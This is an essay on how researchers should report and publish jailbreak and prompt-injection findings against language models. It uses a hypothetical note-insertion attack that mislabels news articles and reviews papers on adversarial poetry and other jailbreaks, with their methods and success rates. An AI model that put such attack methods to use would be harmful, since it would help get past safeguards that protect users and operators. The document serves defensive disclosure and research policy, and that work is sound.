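Most proposals for improving this system start from the observation that developers seldom pass reports on to each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some researchers said they often had to fill in several different forms about one problem. If a researcher gives up after the first form, the other developers' models remain exposed.

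Part of Cattell and colleagues' coordinated flaw disclosure is extending what counts as reportable beyond ordinary security flaws, so a company couldn't dismiss a wrong label just because nobody had broken into anything. That would help with category injection, which falls between the usual definitions. But a broader definition doesn't by itself establish who must tell the other developers.

With FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, the finder answers as few as six questions and gets one report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list that includes CERT/CC and dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The tool doesn't store reports by default, so it's a less attractive target for thieves than a central archive would be.

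FLARE-AI can't make anyone reply. Its designers have tested early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to it. Sending a report to thirty organisations with one click is only a good idea if the finder trusts all thirty to keep it private.

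Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive reports, grade them by one published standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time. It would also pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to, publish figures on how quickly each company repairs its models, and help developers share defences. Finders would not have to negotiate with each developer, and no company would grade its own flaws. But a body that depends on developers' money might find it hard to embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also assume that most jailbreaks get fixed, so the clearinghouse would need a rule for publishing an unfixed class of attack such as category injection.

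Two existing arrangements could help researchers warn some developers before publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws, but it leaves out developers that aren't members. The US government is also setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which Anthropic has agreed to take part, but a misfiled job application might fall outside its purpose.

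Testing an attack may break a developer's terms of use, so researchers may need legal protection. One form is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws but only 18% of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover attacks that the policy excludes. Each promise also binds only the company that makes it, so someone who tests five developers' models may need five. A law could protect good-faith research on all the models. Protection doesn't ensure that the report reaches anyone, but without it the finder might test fewer models or not report at all.

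For now, CERT/CC is probably the best place to send a report about a category-injection attack, with copies to the developers whose models the finder tested. It accepts reports about any system, has decades of practice with flaws that affect many companies, and publishes after its deadline even if nobody has a fix. FLARE-AI makes CERT/CC easier to reach. A developer's own programme is useful for discussing technical details, but the developer has no duty to other developers and little reason to help them.

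None of these bodies has a list of the operators, though. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a partial answer, in which organisations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta might follow reports about one of its own models, while a government agency follows anything that affects cybersecurity. An employer could follow a tag for programs that screen job applications, and would then hear about an attack even if the finder didn't know the employer existed. But the warning would have to be general, because an attacker could subscribe to the same tag.

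## How much of the attack to publish, and when

A research paper usually contains much more than a general warning, so the finder has to decide how much detail to publish. More detail makes it easier to test systems and build defences, but some details also make it easy for readers to work out others that the finder withheld.

### Seven levels of detail

Suppose the finder has moved football reports to the world-news page and is now writing the paper. From least to most, it could contain:

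| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | How easily a reader could work out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| That programs which sort text have a weakness | A reason to check which decisions depend on a label | With difficulty, unless the likely weaknesses are few |
| A name, such as "category injection" | A term to search for and use in reports | Fairly easily, if the name describes the method |
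| The cause | A way to look for defences and avoid risky designs | By trial and error |
| Success rates | An idea of which systems are most exposed | By trial and error, but with a better idea of where to start |
| An example with parts removed | Something to look for in their own records | Often quickly, if the missing part is short |
| Working prompts | A test they can run the same day | There is little left to work out |
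| Code | A test they can repeat on thousands of texts and on later models | There is nothing left to work out, and the code may write new prompts |

The first level resembles one of Project Zero's early announcements. An operator can take many precautions with the first three levels, such as requiring an editor's approval for alerts, but a developer needs more. Khan and P retrained Laya on attack sentences, which they couldn't have done with only a name and an explanation. The finder can therefore send developers the prompts and code privately, and publish a shorter account for everyone else.

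Deciding how to publish success rates is harder. Naming the system that gave the attacker's answer most often helps buyers avoid it, but also lets attackers target it first. A range across all the systems is less useful to attackers, but buyers can't tell from it which system did worst. One compromise is to publish the range first and each system's rate a few months later, after the developers have had time to respond.

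Papers also tend to explain both why the model fails and how the researchers produced their attack texts. Operators mostly need to know why the model fails, but an account of how to produce the texts may be nearly as useful to an attacker as the code.

### What leaving out the code achieves

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) measured how much the original code helps an AI agent reproduce five published jailbreaks. The agent rebuilt each attack twice, once from the paper's text alone and once from both the text and the code. The versions built from text alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% for those built with the code and 77.0% in the original papers.

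The text alone was enough to reach about 86% of the published success rate. The code mostly supplied small details that papers tend to leave out, such as default settings. In at least one case, the version built from the text had a higher success rate than the original paper reported.

Five attacks are a small sample, and an attack would be harder to rebuild from a paper that said less about its method. But if a paper describes the method fully, withholding only the code is unlikely to stop many people. Defenders can use the same kind of agent, which weakens the argument in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that they don't have enough time to manage without the code.

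The finder can run a similar test before publishing by asking a colleague who has read only the draft to spend a day trying to rebuild the attack with an AI agent's help. If the colleague succeeds within a few hours, keeping the prompts private will do little to slow attackers, and the finder may need to remove part of the explanation too. If the colleague fails, the finder has some evidence that withholding the prompts will slow attackers down, though a more skilled reader might still succeed.

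### What five papers kept back

Researchers who publish attacks on AI models differ widely in how much they disclose and when. Five papers from November 2025 to June 2026 show the range. All five are about getting past safeguards, so they are relevant here mainly for their approach to disclosure.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answered harmful requests written as verse. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, presented an automated attack on the classifiers that guard some models in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) studied attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation in *ADVERSA*. Mukhopadhyay (2026) applied a known attack on text models to image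 generators in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*. Wang, Li and colleagues (June 2026) combined features of several existing attacks in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*.

| Paper | Private warning to | Length of notice | Held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues, November 2025 | All the companies, according to press reports | Some time before publication | The 20 handwritten poems | Safety |
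| Davies and colleagues, February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, which checked some of the claims | Tests in November, paper in February | Some methods, and jailbreak text that people had written | "To reduce proliferation risk" |
| Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026 | Nobody | None | The attack prompts, and two of the five goals | Exact wording might help attackers more than researchers |
| Mukhopadhyay, May 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI | Some time before submission | Many of the generated images | The images are harmful |
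| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | No mention in the discussion or conclusion | No mention there | The paper links to public research materials | The materials are meant for testing models |

A common rule is hard to find in this table. One researcher released the tools without the prompts, while another published the prompts but withheld the results.

Owiredu-Ashley told no developer because the general approaches were already in the literature and he had found no new technical flaw. That's a fair reason not to have an embargo, but it doesn't justify leaving developers uninformed. A developer can know about a kind of attack without knowing that it works on its newest model. The study reported four successes in 15 conversations with three recent models, and the three companies could have used those results.

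The material he released may also undermine his decision to withhold the attack prompts. The paper lists the model that writes these prompts among its releases, so anyone who runs that model can presumably get more of them. The paper also promises the conversation logs, which record each attack prompt next to the answer, so somebody has to remove the prompts before release. Even then, an answer may reveal much of the prompt or contain the material the attacker wanted.

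Mukhopadhyay released the code and all the attack prompts but only some of the images. A reader with the code and prompts could generate similar images, so the restriction mainly spares people from seeing disturbing pictures. In his ethics statement, he writes that he describes the prompts "at a high level of abstraction", yet he prints a table of them. A reviewer who read only the statement would misunderstand what the paper discloses.

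He calls the absence of a defence "a principled choice". In his view, an untested remedy could make readers think the problem was solved and steer researchers towards one fix before anyone understood the whole weakness. That is a good argument against recommending an untested remedy, but it doesn't explain why he didn't test one. He suggests several measures, including a limit on the length of conversations. If he had tested these and found that two failed, developers would have saved some time.

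Mukhopadhyay also argues that a quick, well-documented disclosure is better than a fuller evaluation six months later. For a weakness that nobody can fix soon, this seems right as long as developers are notified first. But he acknowledges that he had no confirmation of any fix, and notice "before submission" could mean one day or six months.

Wang and colleagues make it easy for others to repeat their work. They also advise defenders to have the model work out what a request is for before answering it. But they don't say in their discussion whether they tried to contact anyone.

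Davies and colleagues come closest to setting a good example for others who find attacks. They explain the core method and recommend defending against it by looking for suspicious patterns across requests instead of judging each one alone. They leave out improvements to the attack's speed and reliability, explaining that readers don't need these to understand the method. The attack took months to develop, so an attacker could need considerable time to work out the missing parts, although the results in *Jailbreak Foundry* suggest that an AI agent could fill some of the gaps. Someone publishing a category-injection attack may have less to leave out, because a working attack can be a single sentence.

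### Adversarial poetry

In the poetry paper, Bisconti and colleagues named an attack class but kept the attack texts private. Many people who find a category-injection attack will consider doing the same. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and tried them on 25 models from nine providers. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, from 0% on GPT-5-nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had a model rewrite 1,200 requests from a standard safety test as verse, which raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%.

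The paper gives the success rates for each model and subject, and outlines how the researchers converted the requests. It leaves out the 20 poems and instead includes a harmless one with the same structure, about baking a cake.

The cake poem shows the form of the attack and hides only the dangerous subject. That makes some sense for a jailbreak, because a reader could paste a real poem into a chatbot and perhaps get instructions for a weapon. The same editing would be useless for category injection, where the subject is usually harmless. Replacing the football report with a recipe would hide nothing, because an attacker needs the inserted note, not the report.

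The paper's title had also revealed most of the method. Anyone who read only WIRED's headline, *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), knew to try writing a harmful request as a poem.

The team told WIRED that the poems were "too dangerous to share with the public", according to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*. But Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, also said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Under Wraps* that the poems were something "that almost everybody can do". His colleague Federico Pierucci told DW, for *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), that the team had no specialist writers and might be terrible poets.

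The poems could be dangerous and easy to write. Some people who would never write one might still paste one, as job applicants did with phrases for their résumés. But if nearly anyone can write a poem that works, keeping 20 of them private protects only against the laziest attackers. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the team should release its data.

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 December that the researchers had contacted all the companies before publishing and offered them the full dataset, but that only Anthropic had replied, to confirm that it was reviewing the study. Prandi, however, told The Verge, in an interview reposted as Techyes' *Ai chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*, that several companies had replied but didn't seem too concerned. He supposed they received many such warnings every day. The team had also told the police, as it was required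 to because of the nature of some of the material. The paper doesn't mention any of this.

A company that doesn't reply may still be working on the problem. But Pierucci pointed out that people can rewrite a request in countless ways, so training a model to recognise poems would leave many other styles uncovered. In May, the Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) still listed poetry among the many ways around safeguards, though this doesn't show that any particular model was still vulnerable.

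Anyone can test the general claim by writing a poem, and other work soon built on it. The following month, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied the idea to Portuguese, which the original study hadn't covered. The original team extended it to stories in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026). In May, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reported that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for the attack to succeed. These papers make it more likely that the weakness is real and extends beyond poetry.

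However, readers can't check the 62% figure without the 20 poems. They can't fully check the 43% figure either, because the model that converted the 1,200 requests used five of the private poems as style examples. Bisconti and colleagues chose open models to grade the answers so that outsiders could audit the results, but this helps much less when they can't see the questions.

The published figures let readers catch some mistakes. Bisconti and colleagues write that verse made attacks up to three times as successful in their introduction, but 18 times in their abstract. Their table supports the larger figure for one model, which went from 2.93% to 55.44%. They also write that the handwritten poems succeeded 45–55% of the time on Anthropic's models, but the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. One of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer harmful answers to requests converted to verse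 than to the originals, so the effect was less uniform than the text suggests.

Seven of the ten researchers were affiliated with DexAI, an AI ethics and safety company, and one of Schneier's readers passed on a complaint that the paper was really marketing. This is another reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The team could have given the poems to a second laboratory to rerun the test and publish only the success rates.

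### When nobody can repeat the experiment

Keeping prompts private also conflicts with what conferences ask of researchers. USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, introduced an open-science policy for its 2025 meeting, under which researchers should share their data and code by default and justify anything they withhold. They also have to discuss the ethics of their work.

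NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has researchers state on a checklist whether their paper provides open access to its data and code. They can answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist also covers safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. A finder would have to explain to USENIX any decision to keep the prompts private, and may have to explain the safeguards to NeurIPS if the prompts are released. The finder and the reviewers still have to decide how much detail is appropriate.

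Some researchers compromise by offering access on request. Owiredu-Ashley invites researchers who want to repeat his work to request the full material, while Mukhopadhyay offers the full dataset to "vetted" safety researchers who sign an agreement. This takes little effort and is better than offering nothing, but it leaves one person to decide who counts as a genuine researcher. That person might ignore a student without a university address, or could be fooled by a patient attacker with a convincing fake biography. Whoever holds the material also has an obvious reason to refuse critics, and if they change jobs and stop answering email, the evidence may disappear.

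It would help if the finder published the conditions for access in advance and promised to answer requests within a set time. The finder could also leave a copy with a university office or a public institute, so that access doesn't depend on one person. These steps don't remove the risk of a leak, so the finder should share only what the requester needs. Someone checking a success rate needs the prompts but probably not the code that generates new ones.

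One trustworthy outside team is enough to replicate a result independently. For the attack on the news program, the finder could send that team the inserted notes, the articles, the exact model versions and the rule for counting a success. The team would run the test and publish its own success rate. It could also write new notes from the paper's description to check whether the attack works only with the original wording.

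Even public attacks can be hard to reproduce. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* identified each attack's possible settings from its technical documentation and chose those that worked best, but still couldn't always match the original success rates. One likely reason is that some of the attacks are several years old, and the models in the original tests may have been easier to fool. If the prompts are also secret, a reader who gets a lower rate can't tell whether the model has improved, the settings differ or the first result was a mistake.

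An affected developer can also confirm a result. Anthropic confirmed to Davies and colleagues that their attack would have met its reward programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and a company has little reason to confirm such an unwelcome result unless it is true. But a company has more reason to dispute a weak result than to publish a precise figure for a strong one, so its confirmation doesn't replace an independent test.

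The finder can also show that nobody has altered the withheld prompts since publication. Khan and P recorded a digital fingerprint of their filter before testing it on new attacks, and the finder could publish one for the file of prompts. If the prompts are released later, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. An attacker might guess a short prompt by fingerprinting thousands of likely sentences and looking for a match. The finder can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before fingerprinting it.

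### When to publish if no fix is coming

An embargo on an ordinary software vulnerability usually ends when the patch comes out. Category-injection attacks have no complete fix in prospect, so the finder needs another way to decide when to publish, and a fixed date is the simplest. The wait should be long enough for developers to reproduce the attack and for a few operators to add checks. The finder should measure it from the first report to the day the paper becomes public, which may be months before a conference accepts it.

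The finder doesn't have to release everything on that day. Here is one possible schedule:

| Time since the first report | What the finder releases |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Full details, privately, to developers and CERT/CC |
| Day 90 | The name, the cause, a range of success rates, the partial defences and a fingerprint of the prompts |
| Month 6 | Results on newer models, with a figure for each |
| Month 12 | Either the prompts or a public explanation of why they are still private |

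The 90 days are borrowed from Project Zero's practice, and CERT/CC's 45 might be enough if only a few operators need to act.

If the attack appears in use before day 90, the finder should publish the warning early. Finding the same kind of note in several articles submitted to a newspaper is good evidence of use, but a rumour on a forum probably isn't. The finder can ask the first recipients to look for such notes in their records, since they are the most likely to see one.

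Early publication should include whatever helps operators recognise the attack, such as where in an article the notes tend to appear, but it doesn't have to include the prompts. Attackers already using the method know at least one version of them, but most other people don't, and attacks on some software flaws that were already being exploited rose enormously after disclosure. If someone else publishes working prompts, withholding the same ones achieves little, though the finder may still have stronger versions worth keeping private.

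If the finder withholds the prompts, it is better to set a date for reviewing that decision, and to name the result that would change it, than to promise to release them once developers have fixed the weakness, because developers may never fix it. For example, the finder might release the prompts if they succeed less than 5% of the time on the current versions of every system in the paper. Otherwise, the finder could keep them private for another year and publish the latest success rates.

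Even a 5% rule doesn't protect operators who still run an old copy of an open model. The finder should check how many people still use that version before releasing anything that works on it. Eventually, though, a prompt becomes so little use to attackers that the benefit of letting others check the original result outweighs the remaining risk.

Retesting needs some care, because a developer may have trained its model on the very prompts the finder sent. Suppose 50 inserted notes moved articles to the chosen section 40% of the time in the original test. Six months later, the finder tries the same 50 notes and 50 new ones written in the same way (the numbers are invented):

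| Success rate of the original notes | Success rate of the new notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 39% | Little has changed |
| 2% | 35% | The developer has blocked the known notes but not the class |
| 3% | 6% | The developer has found a good partial defence |

A finder who retested only the original notes couldn't tell the second result from the third. The finder should also record the exact version of each model. If a newer model does worse than the old one, its developer should hear about it before the public does, even though the attack is no longer a secret.

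### What a reviewer should look for

A sentence such as "we followed responsible disclosure norms" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A good disclosure statement gives the dates of the reports, the replies, and the reason for withholding each item. It also reports which defences the finder tried and how often the attack still succeeded. For the news program, it might read like this (all the details are invented):

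> We reported this attack to the developers of all five systems and to CERT/CC on 2 March. Four developers replied, and two of them reproduced it. We published on 31 May, 90 days after the first report. The attack succeeded in 40% of attempts with no defence. Telling the model to ignore notes in the article reduced this to 28%, and a check for category names reduced it to 15%. We know of no complete defence. We are withholding the 50 inserted notes because anyone could paste them into an article. A second laboratory ran all 50 and got a success rate of 37%. A colleague who had read only this paper wrote a working note in three hours, so we don't expect withholding ours to stop a determined attacker. Our university's research office will give the notes to researchers who meet the conditions on its website, and will answer requests within two weeks. We will retest in November and review our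 decision next March. One of us advises a company that sells filters for inserted text.

A reviewer should compare a statement like this with everything the researchers plan to release, including the logs and any model that writes attacks. Here, the reviewer might ask what happened with the developer that didn't reply, or whether the researchers should withhold the notes if a colleague needed only three hours. The researchers may have good answers, but they should give them before publishing, because they can't take the paper back.
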